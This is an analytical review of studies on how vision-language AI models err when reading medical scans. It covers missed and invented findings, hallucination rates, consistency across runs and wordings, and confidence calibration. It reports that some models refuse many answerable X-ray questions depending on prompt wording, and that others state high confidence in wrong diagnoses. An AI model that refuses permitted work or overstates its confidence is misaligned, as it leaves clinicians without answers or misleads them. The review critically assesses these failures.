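Datta and colleagues classified the models' errors by reading their written reasoning on the RadLE cases. They adapted lists that radiologists use for their own mistakes and refined them in review sessions with radiologists and cognitive psychologists. The models had one image per case and no history, so the classification leaves out errors that involve earlier scans, poor scanning technique or communication between doctors. All the published examples come from GPT-5, the best model in the test.

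| Type of error | Correct diagnosis | What GPT-5 wrote |
|---|---|---|
| Missed finding | Ureterocele: the lower end of the ureter balloons into the bladder | Nothing about the ballooning, which radiologists could see clearly |
| Hallucinated finding | The same patient | Many cysts in both kidneys, which were normal, and so polycystic kidney disease |
| Wrong location | Hydatid cyst (caused by a tapeworm) in the right atrium of the heart | A cyst in the mediastinum, the space between the lungs, without placing it in the heart |
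| Wrong interpretation | Dislocation where the collarbone meets the shoulder blade | A raised collarbone, which was right, but then a dislocated shoulder joint |
| Stopping too early | Joubert syndrome, an inherited malformation of the brainstem and cerebellum | Damage to the nerve coating in the pons, part of the brainstem, with "no further explanations needed" |
| Conclusion that contradicts the findings | Abnormal chest X-ray with overinflated lungs | A slender heart and lowered diaphragms, both signs of overinflation, and then a normal X-ray |

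Datta and colleagues classify missed, hallucinated and misplaced findings as perception errors. They classify wrong interpretation and stopping too early as interpretation errors, and a contradictory conclusion as a communication error.

One answer can contain several errors. In the patient with the ureterocele, GPT-5 missed the sign of the right diagnosis and reported many cysts in both kidneys that were not there. Its diagnosis of polycystic kidney disease was wrong, though it followed reasonably from those cysts. The disease runs in families, so a doctor who believed the answer might also have sent the patient's relatives for tests.

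### Patterns of bias

Datta and colleagues also describe four biases that can accompany any of these errors. One is anchoring, or sticking to a first idea. In one case, a patient's thigh bone had not formed properly, but GPT-5 started from the assumption that both hips were displaced. It briefly mentioned features of the right diagnosis in one leg, then returned to its first idea and diagnosed a developmental hip disorder.

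Another type of error is availability bias, a tendency to give diagnoses common in the training data. GPT-5 tended to explain unusual chest scans as acute illnesses, such as pneumonia or a clot in the lung, when the patients had rarer conditions, such as scimitar syndrome, in which a vein from the lung drains into the wrong place.

The evidence that models prefer to name common diseases is weak. A reader who cannot make out a rare malformation and has to guess should guess something common, so repeated wrong answers of "pneumonia" could result from missed findings alone. To show a real preference, researchers would have to compare how often a model names pneumonia when it is wrong with how often a reader who sees equally little does so. On RadM-Bench, every model given images did better on the rare diseases among the teaching cases, which also counts against a general preference for common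 ones. Datta and colleagues themselves call the biases observed tendencies, not established mechanisms.

In one example of inattention, a patient had high pressure in the veins of the abdomen, with a shrunken liver, an enlarged spleen and swollen veins in the oesophagus. GPT-5 discussed only a dark area in the spleen that was an artefact of the scan. The fourth bias, framing, concerns the question's wording. A patient had abnormal bridges between two pairs of bones in the foot. GPT-5 identified both but named only one in its answer, probably because the prompt demanded a single diagnosis. The test is at least partly at fault, since a radiologist writing an ordinary report would have listed both.

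### Sorting errors at the boundary

Many errors fit more than one type. For example, if a model answers "pneumonia" when a patient has a partly collapsed lung, the right error type depends on what the model wrote and what the X-ray shows.

| Model's text | X-ray | Type of error |
|---|---|---|
| "White patch in the right lung, so pneumonia" | No patch, only overlapping normal tissue | Hallucinated finding, or a normal structure misread |
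| The same | A patch, and the lung has visibly shrunk, which points to collapse | Missed finding, because the text omits the shrinkage |
| "White patch and a smaller right lung, so pneumonia" | The same | Wrong interpretation |
| "White patch in the right lung, so pneumonia" | A patch, and nothing that separates infection from collapse | Overconfidence, since one image can't settle the diagnosis |
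| "Pneumonia" | Any of these | Impossible to tell |

A rater has to check whether each described finding is in the image, whether the text leaves out anything important, and whether the conclusion follows from the description. In the second row, the model may have detected the shrinkage but given it too little weight. Because the text doesn't mention it, the rater would still record a missed finding.

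The hydatid cyst is also a borderline case. GPT-5's location was imprecise but not strictly wrong, because the heart lies within the mediastinum. The imprecision still matters, because a cyst inside a heart chamber poses a different surgical problem from one beside the heart.

In *Beyond Classification Accuracy* (2025), two neurologists independently sorted 100 randomly chosen wrong answers about neurological cases and agreed well (kappa 0.82). After settling their disagreements, they attributed 51 answers to faulty reasoning from correctly observed features, 27 to misread or missed features, 13 to hallucinated findings and 9 to missing medical knowledge.

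The experts who audited MedThinkVQA agreed with each other just as closely, but they attributed most errors to misread or missed image evidence. Raters can apply a set of categories consistently even if the categories don't identify the true cause. The neurologists gave each wrong answer one main cause, while the MedThinkVQA experts judged individual steps, including some that led to right answers. A share of "reasoning errors" is therefore hard to interpret without knowing what the raters counted.

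Error classifications made by a single rater are weaker evidence still. Lotfinia and colleagues had one radiologist classify 22 wrong answers that two systems had given with high confidence. With only one rater, agreement can't be measured, and 22 answers are too few to give reliable shares for each type of error. RadLE provides neither counts nor a measure of agreement. Datta and colleagues write that errors of perception, especially missed findings, are common, but they give no figures to support this.

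### Why written reasoning can mislead raters

All these classifications depend on the text a model writes, which may not show what produced the answer. Gu and colleagues found medically sound explanations attached to wrong answers and invented reasoning attached to right ones. Datta and colleagues collected GPT-5's reasoning through ChatGPT's website, which displays only a summary, so a step missing from the summary may still have taken place.

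A plausible explanation is poor evidence that a model has read a scan correctly. In the Aachen study, von der Stück and colleagues had two radiologists judge whether the findings each model described fitted its diagnosis, whether or not those findings were in the image. Gemini 2.0's findings fitted in 95.6% of 180 cases and ChatGPT-4o's in 93.9%. The paper reports an average of 70.2% for all seven systems, but that total leaves out LLaVA-Med, and the figures for the individual systems average 79.6%. The models had to name the finding that led them to the diagnosis, which a model can do from textbook knowledge once it has chosen a disease.

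Raters who rely on a model's written answer can also put an error in the wrong category. In Kale and Bajwa's test, some models answered "no pneumothorax" even though their vision encoders had passed on at least part of the signal. A rater reading the answers would have recorded a missed finding.

Changing the input is a better way to find the cause of an error. If a model gets the diagnosis right once someone supplies the missing finding, its reasoning was probably adequate. On MedThinkVQA, giving GPT-5 an expert's summary removed about three-quarters of its errors, though partly because the summary revealed some of the diagnosis.

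### How often models report what is not there

Von der Stück and colleagues provide the most detailed figures on hallucination for ordinary scans. Two radiologists independently checked all 2,520 readings and counted a hallucination if the system described a finding that was not in the image or misidentified the type of scan or the body part. The table shows the hallucination rates beside the share of wrong diagnoses, which can be calculated from the paper's counts.

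| System | Image alone: hallucination / wrong diagnosis | With patient details: hallucination / wrong diagnosis |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.0 | 60% / 78% | 43% / 64% |
| ChatGPT-4o | 84% / 87% | 61% / 67% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 84% / 88% | 73% / 73% |
| LLaVA-Med | 82% / 98% | 65% / 81% |
| Google Vision AI | 87% / 91% | 72% / 77% |
| LLaVA | 86% / 94% | 79% / 89% |
| Perplexity | 87% / 90% | 79% / 81% |

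The overall rate was 74.4%. It was highest on MRI (78.3%), followed by radiographs (73.9%) and CT (71.7%). In one example, ChatGPT-4o reported a compression fracture on a normal CT of the spine.

For most systems, the rates of wrong diagnosis and hallucination are close. A model that names the wrong disease will usually describe signs of that disease, so the hallucination rate partly counts wrong diagnoses a second time. Gemini 2.0 is the clearest exception. When given only the image, it made a wrong diagnosis without any hallucination in at least 18% of cases.

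The overall error rate fell from 81.4% to 67.4% when the prompt included patient details, but that prompt also named the type of scan, and the patient's complaint often hinted at the body part. Unsurprisingly, errors about the type of scan or the body part fell from 6.8% of readings to 2.5%. These errors were rare with either prompt but could be glaring. For example, ChatGPT-4o mistook a CT of a knee for one of an elbow.

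The paper's breakdown by subtype gives the same number, 1,875, for readings with a fabricated finding and for readings with any hallucination. The first number should be slightly lower, because the researchers counted refusals to answer as errors about the type of scan, and a refusal contains no fabricated finding. At least 1,758 readings, or 70%, must have contained a fabricated finding.

Rates from different studies look contradictory until one compares what the researchers counted.

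| Study | What counted as a hallucination | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| Von der Stück and colleagues | A finding not in the image, or the wrong scan type or body part | 52–83% of readings, by system |
| Eun Kyoung Hong and colleagues, chest X-ray reports | Anything that was not in the input, such as an earlier scan | 5–55% of reports, by system |
| Lim and colleagues, chest X-ray reports | Content that one X-ray cannot support, not counting false findings | 0.3–17% of reports, by model |
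| *Beyond Classification Accuracy* | An invented finding as the main cause of a wrong answer | 13% of wrong answers |

A report that invents a pneumothorax but never mentions an earlier scan, for example, could score well on Lim and colleagues' measure and badly on von der Stück and colleagues'.

### Missed lesions, false alarms and wrong labels

The bone-tumour test in *Performance of multimodal large language models* allows a complete count of errors, because a wrong answer could take only three forms. The model could miss the lesion, report a lesion on a normal radiograph, or detect a lesion and mislabel it as benign or malignant. The published rates imply these figures for the 3,646 radiographs:

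| Model | Wrong answers | Missed lesion | False alarm | Wrong label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | about 880 | 64% | 17% | 19% |
| MedGemma 4B | about 1,380 | 23% | 62% | 15% |
| DeepSeek-VL2 | about 1,720 | 40% | 50% | 10% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | about 1,880 | 3% | 78% | 20% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | about 2,540 | 1% | 69% | 30% |

The models read the same images with the same prompt, yet their typical errors were nearly opposite. Whether general-purpose models mostly miss lesions or mostly invent them therefore depends on the model.

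The most common type of error also depends on the share of radiographs that show a tumour. Half the radiographs in this test did. If only 50 of 1,000 did, and sensitivity and specificity stayed the same, GPT-5.2 would miss about 16 tumours and raise about 80 false alarms, so false alarms would then be its most common error.

Most of GPT-5.2's errors on cancers were wrong labels. The figures imply that it detected at least 130 of the 228 malignant tumours but called them benign. This may be worse for the patient than a miss, because the tumour is found and then dismissed as harmless. The prompt forbade explanations, so the answers don't show whether a false alarm was an invented lesion or a misread normal structure.

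A model that writes a whole report isn't told what to look for, and misses can be its most common error. Liu and colleagues scored chest CT reports for 18 abnormalities. Two earlier specialised models mentioned fewer than 16% of the abnormalities present. Liu and colleagues' own model, RadSight, mentioned 32%, and 45% of the abnormalities it reported were present.

### Side, number and size

In *Limitations in Chest X‐Ray Interpretation by Vision‐Capable Large Language Models* (2025), two lung specialists checked how four models from 2024 described 247 chest X-rays. Thirty were normal, and the rest had obvious, typical findings. The only prompt was "Please describe the image." A description was fully correct if it had the right diagnosis in the right place, and partly correct if it mentioned the abnormality but got something wrong.

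| Model | Abnormal X-rays with the finding unmentioned (of 217) | Finding mentioned | Of these, on the wrong side |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 120 (55%) | 97 | 30 |
| Gemini 1.0 | 128 (59%) | 89 | 27 |
| GPT-4o | 147 (68%) | 70 | 21 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 177 (82%) | 40 | 4 |

GPT-4o described all 30 normal X-rays as normal, but it also failed to mention the main finding on two-thirds of the abnormal ones. Its perfect score on the normal X-rays is therefore weak evidence that it could tell normal X-rays from abnormal ones.

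Three of the four models put about 30% of the findings they mentioned on the wrong side. The rate for one-sided findings must be higher, because some findings, such as fluid throughout both lungs, have no wrong side. One possible cause is that doctors display a chest X-ray as if the patient were facing the reader, which puts the patient's right lung on the left of the picture. A model that reports the side as it appears in the picture will be wrong every time. GPT-4o read the printed side marker on 68 of the X-rays, so it often had the information it needed.

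Number had a large effect. Over all four models, the detection rate was 55.0% for X-rays with several tumours and 10.2% for those with one. The models need not have handled the two kinds differently. If a model has a 10.2% chance of noticing each tumour, and the chances are independent, it will notice at least one of seven tumours 53% of the time:

$$1 - (1 - 0.102)^7 \approx 0.53$$

The models mentioned larger findings more often, at least within one disease. They mentioned 5% of minimal collections of fluid around the lung, 20% of small ones, 30% of moderate ones and 47.5% of massive ones. They also mentioned 98.3% of pacemakers, which are large and bright, and none of the thin catheters that run from an arm vein towards the heart. However, they mentioned an enlarged heart, also a large finding, on only 17.5% of the X-rays that showed one, perhaps because the reader has to compare the heart's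 width with the chest's instead of noticing an unusual patch.

These models are more than two years old, and "describe the image" is a vaguer request than "what is wrong with this patient?", so the numbers are a baseline and don't show how well current models perform.

### Location and other basic attributes

Perception-Bench, a July 2026 benchmark by Liu and colleagues, tests the same basic skills on about 1.1 million questions. For questions about attributes, such as a lesion's location, size, density or shape, they took the correct answers from radiologists' reports and used a language model to grade the replies. A size within 10% of the correct one earned a full mark, and a size 10% to 30% off earned half. For a 6 mm nodule, an answer of 7 mm would earn half a mark and 8 mm would earn nothing.

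| Task | Qwen3-VL-8B | InternVL3.5-8B | Best existing medical model | RadSight-8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Describe a lesion's attributes (score out of 100) | 34.5 | 37.8 | 40.8 | 54.2 |
| Draw a box around a disease on an X-ray (average IoU × 100) | 17.1 | 21.9 | 22.4 | 35.2 |
| Name the disease in a marked region of an X-ray | 23.4% | 10.6% | 26.6% | 50.1% |
| Name the organ or lesion in a marked region of a CT scan | 30.5% | 35.8% | 37.2% | 96.6% |

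The two general-purpose models, Qwen and InternVL, are small, and the test did not include GPT, Gemini or Claude. RadSight was trained on the same kinds of question, which helps to explain its lead. Even so, its boxes around lesions on CT overlapped very little with the correct ones, with an average IoU × 100 of 8.3 for lesions in the pancreas, 7.6 in the kidney and 2.6 in the liver. Its average was about 64 on the benchmark's main CT test, which includes whole organs.

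Liu and colleagues also show examples of existing models inventing measurements or confusing left and right. Users should be particularly wary of sizes in millimetres, because an ordinary picture file usually carries no scale. Unless the image shows a ruler or the user supplies the scale, a chatbot can only estimate a size from typical anatomy.

### The study behind a 20% error rate

*Chatting Ain't Diagnosing* (Hong, Matalia and Toma, 2026) tested one model from each of five companies, including OpenAI's GPT-5 and Google's Gemini 3 Pro, on the same CT image of one brain. The image showed a stroke caused by a blocked artery on the left side. Four models diagnosed it correctly, and the fifth diagnosed a haemorrhage on the right side. *Not All AI is Built to Diagnose* (Campo, 2026), an article from Toma's university, describes "a 20 percent rate of fundamental diagnostic error", but that figure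 is based on one wrong answer out of five about a single image.

The "fundamental" error was reporting the wrong kind of stroke on the wrong side. This is serious because doctors may give a clot-dissolving drug for a blocked artery, and that drug can be fatal after a haemorrhage. One error in five answers is compatible with a true rate from about 1% to 72%, and results from a single scan don't show how often the error would occur on other scans.

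The four correct models disagreed about when the stroke had begun, which other regions it affected and what other diagnoses were possible. The researchers then had the models grade each other's answers. One model mistook the fresh stroke for old damage and marked down the others' correct answers.

### Comparison with radiologists' errors

Radiologists miss findings too, and Datta and colleagues note that this is one of their most common errors in practice. In Lotfinia and colleagues' second set of X-rays, every image contained the finding being asked about, and the three radiologists each missed it in between 19% and 41% of images. The general-purpose Gemma 4 was wrong on 31% of the 71 images it answered. It did worse than the radiologists' majority answer, but the difference was not significant after correction for multiple comparisons. The radiologists were answering yes/no questions about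 single images from a research collection, so these rates don't apply to their normal work.

Stopping too early, anchoring on a first idea and overlooking part of the image are also familiar human errors. *VLMs lag behind neuroradiologists* found that the models' potentially harmful answers came especially from missed urgent conditions and wrong classification, which are also among the mistakes doctors fear most. The neuroradiologists were about 86% accurate on the same 100 cases, far better than the models, so the models made these errors much more often.

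Some errors, such as overlooking a ureterocele, are ones a radiologist might also make. Others would be strange in a radiologist, such as describing a pattern of cysts in normal kidneys, mistaking a knee for an elbow, or listing the signs of overinflated lungs and then calling the X-ray normal. In Lim and colleagues' study, MedGemma had about as many serious misses as the radiologists but made far more statements that a single X-ray cannot support.

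A model can be as accurate as a human reader and still pose different risks. *Diagnostic Performance of GPT-4o Compared to Radiology Residents* found that GPT-4o was about as accurate as the residents, particularly those with intermediate or advanced experience, on emergency abdominal CT scans, but that it hallucinated often. A supervisor who knows the errors trainees make will look for missed findings, but with a model the supervisor also has to check that the reported findings exist.

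Radiologists sometimes write "left" for "right", usually as a slip while dictating a finding they have located correctly. When a model makes this error, readers cannot tell from the text alone whether it located the finding.

### The same test with a newer model

Few researchers have repeated a test on a newer model and counted the types of error again. Dana Brin and colleagues did so with 230 examinations: 103 CT scans, 74 ultrasound scans and 53 X-rays. Their 2024 paper, *Assessing GPT-4 multimodal performance in radiological image analysis*, tested GPT-4V. In January 2026 they published GPT-5's results on the same examinations with the same prompts. AuntMinnieEurope's *Doubts cast on clinical readiness of ChatGPT-5* describes those results.

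| Result | GPT-4V | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| Correct type of scan | 100% | 100% |
| Correct body region | 87.1% | 97.8% |
| Correct disease | 35.2% | 40.0% |
| At least one hallucinated finding | 46.8% | 60.0% |
| Omitted finding | 16.2% | 22.2% |

Errors about the body region fell by more than four-fifths from GPT-4V to GPT-5. GPT-4V, for example, mistook an ultrasound of a swollen kidney for one of the pelvis and diagnosed gallstones. Naming the body region is much easier than locating a disease within it, so this drop doesn't show that GPT-5 locates lesions correctly.

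Hallucinations increased by more than chance would explain, most of all on CT, where the rate rose from 51.5% to 73.8%. The increase may be only because GPT-5 wrote more, since each extra statement could be wrong. The changes in omissions and overall accuracy are small enough to be due to chance. Accuracy on ultrasound clearly improved, from 9.1% to 33.8%, while accuracy on CT went from 36.4% to 30.1%.

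The comparison is inexact because GPT-4V's percentages probably come from a slightly smaller set of examinations. They don't correspond to whole numbers in the full set (9.1% of 74 ultrasound scans would be 6.7). GPT-5 is also more than a year old, and the newest models may make a different mix of errors.

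## Repeatability, stated confidence and its effect on readers

Someone who doubts a chatbot's reading of a scan can upload the scan again, rephrase the question, or ask how sure the model is. These checks test three different properties. Repeatability is how consistently a model gives the same reading when shown the same image again. Robustness to wording is how consistently it gives the same reading when only the phrasing of the question changes. Calibration is how closely its stated confidence matches the share of its answers that are right. If a model is well calibrated, 80% of the answers it gives with 80% confidence are right.

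A model can give the same answer each time it reads a scan, however the question is phrased, and be perfectly calibrated, yet still be useless. Suppose a quarter of the wrist X-rays in a clinic show a fracture, and a model answers "no fracture, 75% sure" for every one. It is perfectly calibrated because three-quarters of its answers are right, but it misses every fracture. To be useful, confidence must also be higher for right answers than for wrong ones. Researchers measure this with the AUC, which here is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counted as half. The wrist model's confidence never varies, so its AUC is 0.5, the same as guessing.

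### The same image again

A model's answers vary because it usually picks each next word at random, according to the probabilities it calculates. A setting called temperature controls how often it picks less likely words. Users can't set the temperature on consumer websites, and the company may also change the model between visits.

For each model, Datta and colleagues calculated a weighted kappa between each pair of its three runs on the 50 RadLE cases.

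| Model | Average kappa | Range over pairs of runs |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 0.64 | 0.59 to 0.73 |
| OpenAI o3 | 0.61 | 0.54 to 0.75 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.53 | 0.47 to 0.61 |
| Grok 4 | 0.41 | 0.27 to 0.62 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | −0.01 | −0.02 to 0.00 |

These kappas measure agreement between the marks (0, 0.5 or 1), not the diagnoses. If GPT-5 answered "pneumonia" on one run and "lung cancer" on the next, and both were wrong, the two runs counted as agreeing. The diagnoses may therefore have changed more often than the marks.

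Claude's kappa is similar to that of random answering, which Datta and colleagues call poor reproducibility. But nearly all of Claude's marks were 0, and kappa can be low when marks hardly vary, even if agreement is high. All that can be concluded from the figures is that Claude was almost always wrong, not whether it kept naming the same wrong diseases.

Han, Shin and colleagues ran a larger repeat test in *Confidence Measurement Metrics in Multimodal Large Language Models for Ultrasound-Based Radiology Cases* (June 2026), using 94 multiple-choice quiz cases from the website of the Korean Society of Ultrasound in Medicine. Four models each answered every case 20 times at a temperature of 1. Every case included ultrasound images, and some also had MRI, CT or X-rays, with a median of four images per case. The models also received the patient's age, sex and main complaint or history.

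| Model | Agreement over repeated answers (kappa) | First answer right | Most frequent of 20 answers right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.79–0.80 | 70 of 94 (74%) | 68 (72%) |
| GPT-5 | 0.73–0.75 | 63 (67%) | 64 (68%) |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.73–0.76 | 46 (49%) | 52 (55%) |
| GPT-4o | 0.77–0.79 | 41 (44%) | 44 (47%) |

GPT-4o's answers were slightly more consistent across repeated runs than GPT-5's, but it got 20 fewer cases right. Taking the most frequent answer significantly improved only Claude's score. Voting can remove intermittent errors but not those a model makes nearly every time.

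Han and colleagues compared the models with the website's subscribers, who are mainly radiologists and trainees. On the median case 59% of subscribers answered correctly, and the average over all cases was 56.8%. Gemini 3 Pro scored 74%, with a margin of error of about 9 points, so it was probably better than the typical subscriber at these quizzes. Some of the cases date back to 2000, and the models may have been trained on them. Han and colleagues found no drop in accuracy on cases published from February 2025 onwards, but those 22 cases are too few to rule out a moderate drop.

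### The same question in other words

McLaughlin and colleagues asked small open models about pneumonia in different wordings, one of which offered the options "A) Pneumonia" and "B) No pneumonia". Swapping the two options raised MedGemma's accuracy on the same 100 X-rays from 56% to 75%.

The published accuracy and F1 scores show that MedGemma detected 6 of the 50 pneumonias when "Pneumonia" was listed as the first option and 25 when it was listed second. It raised no false alarms in either case, so the order of the options changed its threshold for answering "Pneumonia". The general-purpose LLaVA changed even more, from never choosing "Pneumonia" when it was listed first to choosing it for about two-thirds of the X-rays when it was listed second.

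A model's accuracy can stay the same even when rewording the question changes its answers. LLaVA-Med scored exactly 50% with all six wordings, but it answered "no pneumonia" for all 100 X-rays when choosing between two options and "yes" for all 100 when asked "Does this image contain pneumonia?"

Wording also affected whether a model answered. Gemma's refusals fell from 84 with the plain question to 45 when the question also listed signs to consider, and to 1 when the model had to choose between "A) No pneumonia" and "B) Pneumonia". Across all four diagnoses in the study, leaving out the instruction to answer in one word raised LLaVA's refusals from 0% to 72% and MedGemma's from 1% to 38%. A refusal from one of these models is therefore weak evidence that the image was hard to read.

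Larger and newer models answer more consistently. PSF-Med (2026), an online leaderboard, tests models on yes/no questions about chest X-rays from three collections (MIMIC, PadChest and VinDr), with each question worded several ways. It measures the share of wording pairs to which a model gives different answers. The correct answer to every VinDr question in this test is "yes", so accuracy on those questions is the share of findings the model detected.

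| Model | Answer changed, all collections | Answer changed, VinDr | Findings detected, VinDr |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 9.7% | 17.7% | 35.8% |
| Claude Opus 5, with reasoning | 9.5% | 13.5% | 32.8% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 11.1% | 16.2% | 30.1% |
| Claude Opus 5, no reasoning | 8.4% | 10.6% | 15.0% |
| Kimi K3 | 5.7% | 8.0% | 9.3% |
| GPT-5 mini | 5.9% | 5.1% | 4.2% |

These rates come from the 500 hardest questions in each collection, and PSF-Med warns that they don't represent the benchmark as a whole. The answers should change less often on ordinary questions.

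GPT-5 mini changed its answers least on VinDr because it almost always answered "no", which also made it miss 96% of the findings. If a model says "yes" to a share *q* of questions, and its answers to two wordings of a question are independent, those answers will differ with probability 2*q*(1 − *q*). This probability is 8% for GPT-5 mini and 46% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Correcting for chance gives a kappa of roughly 0.36 for GPT-5 mini and 0.62 for GPT-5.6 Sol, which reverses their order. Ranking models by changed answers alone favors those that rarely report findings.

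Some of the answers would have changed without rewording. When GPT-5 mini received identical MIMIC questions and X-rays a second time, 7.5% of its answers changed, compared with 11.2% between different wordings. Rewording may account for only about a third of its changed answers. Replacing the X-ray with a different one changed 41.6% of answers, so the model did use the image. PSF-Med includes no such repeat test for Claude Opus 5, GPT-5.6 Sol or Kimi K3, so it is unknown how much of their instability comes from wording.

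### Whether stated confidence matches accuracy

To measure calibration, researchers usually sort answers into bands by confidence, such as 80% to 90%, and compare the average confidence in each band with the share of right answers. The expected calibration error (ECE) is the average gap, weighted by the number of answers in each band:

$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{b} \frac{n_b}{N}\,\bigl|\text{accuracy}_b - \text{confidence}_b\bigr|$$

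Suppose a model gives ten answers with 90% confidence and ten with 60%, and six in each group are right. The gap between confidence and accuracy is 0.3 in the first group and zero in the second, so the expected calibration error (ECE) is 0.15.

The Brier score averages the squared difference between the stated confidence and the result, counting a right answer as 1 and a wrong one as 0. Lower scores are better. A model that always states 50% confidence scores 0.25. Unlike the ECE, the Brier score also penalises a model whose confidence never varies.

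Lotfinia and colleagues measured expected calibration errors (ECE) of 0.139 to 0.505 among the systems in their chest X-ray audit. A model that guessed at random on yes/no questions while claiming complete certainty would have an ECE of 0.5.

In the same audit, covering the finding with a black rectangle changed some of the correct answers from the systems that used the images. Average confidence was lower for those answers than for the correct answers that stayed the same. High confidence therefore didn't indicate that an answer depended on the marked part of the image. This pattern is partly expected, because a smaller change to the image is enough to overturn a low-confidence answer.

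Han and colleagues asked each model for a confidence from 0% to 100% with every answer. For the first answer, the expected calibration error was 0.176 for GPT-5, 0.208 for Gemini 3 Pro and 0.340 for Claude Sonnet 4.5. Their Brier scores were 0.230, 0.229 and 0.339. All three would have scored better, at 0.221, 0.190 and 0.250, by always stating their own average accuracy as their confidence. This comparison slightly favors the constant confidence, because a model's accuracy on new cases can't be known beforehand.

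The problem also affects questions about written reports. In *Patient-Facing Radiology Communication with LLMs* (Shin, Park and colleagues, 2026), three older models answered simulated patients' questions about 200 radiology reports, without any images, and rated their confidence from 1 to 10. GPT-4o mini rated its confidence 8 or higher in 93.8% of its most serious errors, Grok 4 in 100% and Claude 3.5 Sonnet in 61.5%. A high rating therefore doesn't rule out a serious error. These figures don't show how much the ratings help, though, because a model that rates nearly every answer 8 or higher will do the same for its errors.

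Doctors are also overconfident on hard cases. In a study by the University of Haifa, the Technion and the Rambam hospital, professionals were right on only about 37% of difficult X-ray cases but remained very confident (reported in Hebrew by Tzur Guetta, 2026, *80% Confidence, Only 37% Success*).

### Using repeated answers to judge confidence

A model's consistency can serve as a measure of its confidence that doesn't depend on what it says about itself. If 19 of 20 answers to the same question agree, the model is probably surer than if 8 do. Han and colleagues compared several such measures with stated confidence. One is the share of the 20 answers that went to the most frequent option. Another, which they call relative entropy, also takes account of how the other answers spread over the *k* options:

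$$R_H = 1 - \frac{H}{\log_2 k}, \qquad H = -\sum_{i=1}^{k} p_i \log_2 p_i$$

Here *pᵢ* is the share of answers that were option *i*. Twenty identical answers give a score of 1, and answers spread evenly over all the options give 0. With five options, a split of 12 and 8 gives 0.58 and a split of 12, 4 and 4 gives 0.41, although the leading option has 60% of the answers in both.

The combined measure multiplies an option's share of the answers by the average confidence the model stated for it. If 12 of 20 answers choose A with an average confidence of 80%, and 8 choose B with 90%, A scores 48 and B 36. The highest score, 48, is used as the model's confidence in A. The table shows how well three of the measures separated right answers from wrong ones (AUC).

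| Model | Stated confidence, first answer | Share of the most frequent answer | Combined measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.532 | 0.790 | 0.826 |
| GPT-5 | 0.719 | 0.740 | 0.767 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.706 | 0.668 | 0.676 |
| GPT-4o | 0.597 | 0.577 | 0.629 |

Gemini 3 Pro had the highest accuracy, but its stated confidence was almost useless for telling which answers were right. Repeating the question fixed this problem. For Claude, asking for a confidence once worked at least as well as asking 20 times. Han and colleagues prefer the combined measure because it was the only one with a significant result for all four models. But with 94 cases, most of the intervals extend about 0.1 on either side of the estimate, and Gemini's improvement over its first stated confidence is the only one in the table that clearly exceeds chance.

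The combined measure also had the lowest ECE for GPT-5 (0.098) and Claude (0.192). This is partly because it multiplies confidence by a share of at most 1, and lowering confidence helps any overconfident model.

GPT-4o gave the same wrong answer so regularly that agreement among its answers was a poor guide to whether they were right.

Repeated free-text answers have to be compared by meaning rather than wording, because "collapsed lung" and "pneumothorax" mean the same thing. In *Hallucination Filtering in Radiology Vision-Language Models Using Discrete Semantic Entropy*, Wienholt, Caselitz and colleagues (2025) measured how much repeated answers differed in meaning and rejected the questions on which they differed most. At one threshold, GPT-4o's accuracy rose from 51.7% on all questions to 76.3% on those that remained, and GPT-4.1's rose from 54.8% to 63.8%.

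The gain comes from answering fewer questions. GPT-4o got 51.7% of all the questions right. Even if the filter kept every one of those, accuracy could reach 76.3% only if at most 68% of the questions remained (0.517 ÷ 0.763). So at least 32% of the questions went unanswered, and nearly a quarter of the remaining answers were still wrong.

### Knowing when not to answer

The first version of RadLE could not test whether models recognise their limits, because its prompt forbade them from expressing uncertainty. RadLE 2.0 asks for a confidence from 0 to 4 with each diagnosis and also accepts "I don't know". The Decoder reports RadLE 2.0 results for 16 models and a panel of radiologists on 200 cases.

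The main score is the Confidence Weighted Index, which runs up to 2,000 points, or 10 per case. A right answer with high confidence earns full points, a wrong one loses the same number, and "I don't know" scores 0. If a reader has a probability *p* of being right and stakes *w* points, the expected score is

$$w\,p - w\,(1-p) = w\,(2p - 1)$$

When a fully confident answer gains 10 points if right and loses 10 if wrong, a reader breaks even at 50% accuracy, gains an average of 2 points per case at 60%, and loses 2 at 40%. Over 200 cases, a model that answers every case with full confidence and gets half of them right scores 0. A model that answers 110 cases with full confidence, gets 90 of those right and declines the other 90 scores 700, even though it has fewer correct answers.

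The Decoder does not give the points for the lower confidence levels. If gains and losses match at those levels too, the break-even point is 50% at every level. A reader who is 60% sure should then always claim full confidence, because the average gain grows with the stake, and a stake of 5 points would earn only 1 on average. The index would reward a model for declining the right cases but, unlike the Brier score, not for telling a 60% chance from a 95% one. Fifty per cent is also a low bar for a diagnosis. If a wrong answer lost three times as many points as a right one earned, a reader would need to be right more than 75% of the time to gain points.

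The radiologists scored 988.7 points, just under half of the maximum, and the best model scored 758. A reader who answered every case with full confidence would have to get about 149 cases right to match the radiologists and about 138 to match the model.

| Index | What it rewards | Leading model |
|---|---|---|
| Confidence Weighted Index | Right answers, weighted by confidence, minus wrong ones | Claude Fable 5 |
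| Accuracy Index | Right answers only | Gemini 3 Pro |
| Handover Readiness Index | Reliable answers, answering enough cases alone, and passing uncertain ones to a radiologist | Meta's Muse Spark 1.1 |

Gemini 3 Pro had the most right answers of any model, nearly as many as the radiologists, but not the highest weighted score. It must have lost more points on wrong answers than Claude Fable 5 did, or stated less confidence in its right ones. Its weak stated confidence on the ultrasound quizzes suggests the first explanation.

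According to The Decoder, several leading commercial models gave many wrong diagnoses with high confidence, and several models would have scored much better by declining more cases. The open-weight and specialised medical models trailed the radiologists by the most. They attempted nearly every case and were often wrong, usually with medium or high confidence.

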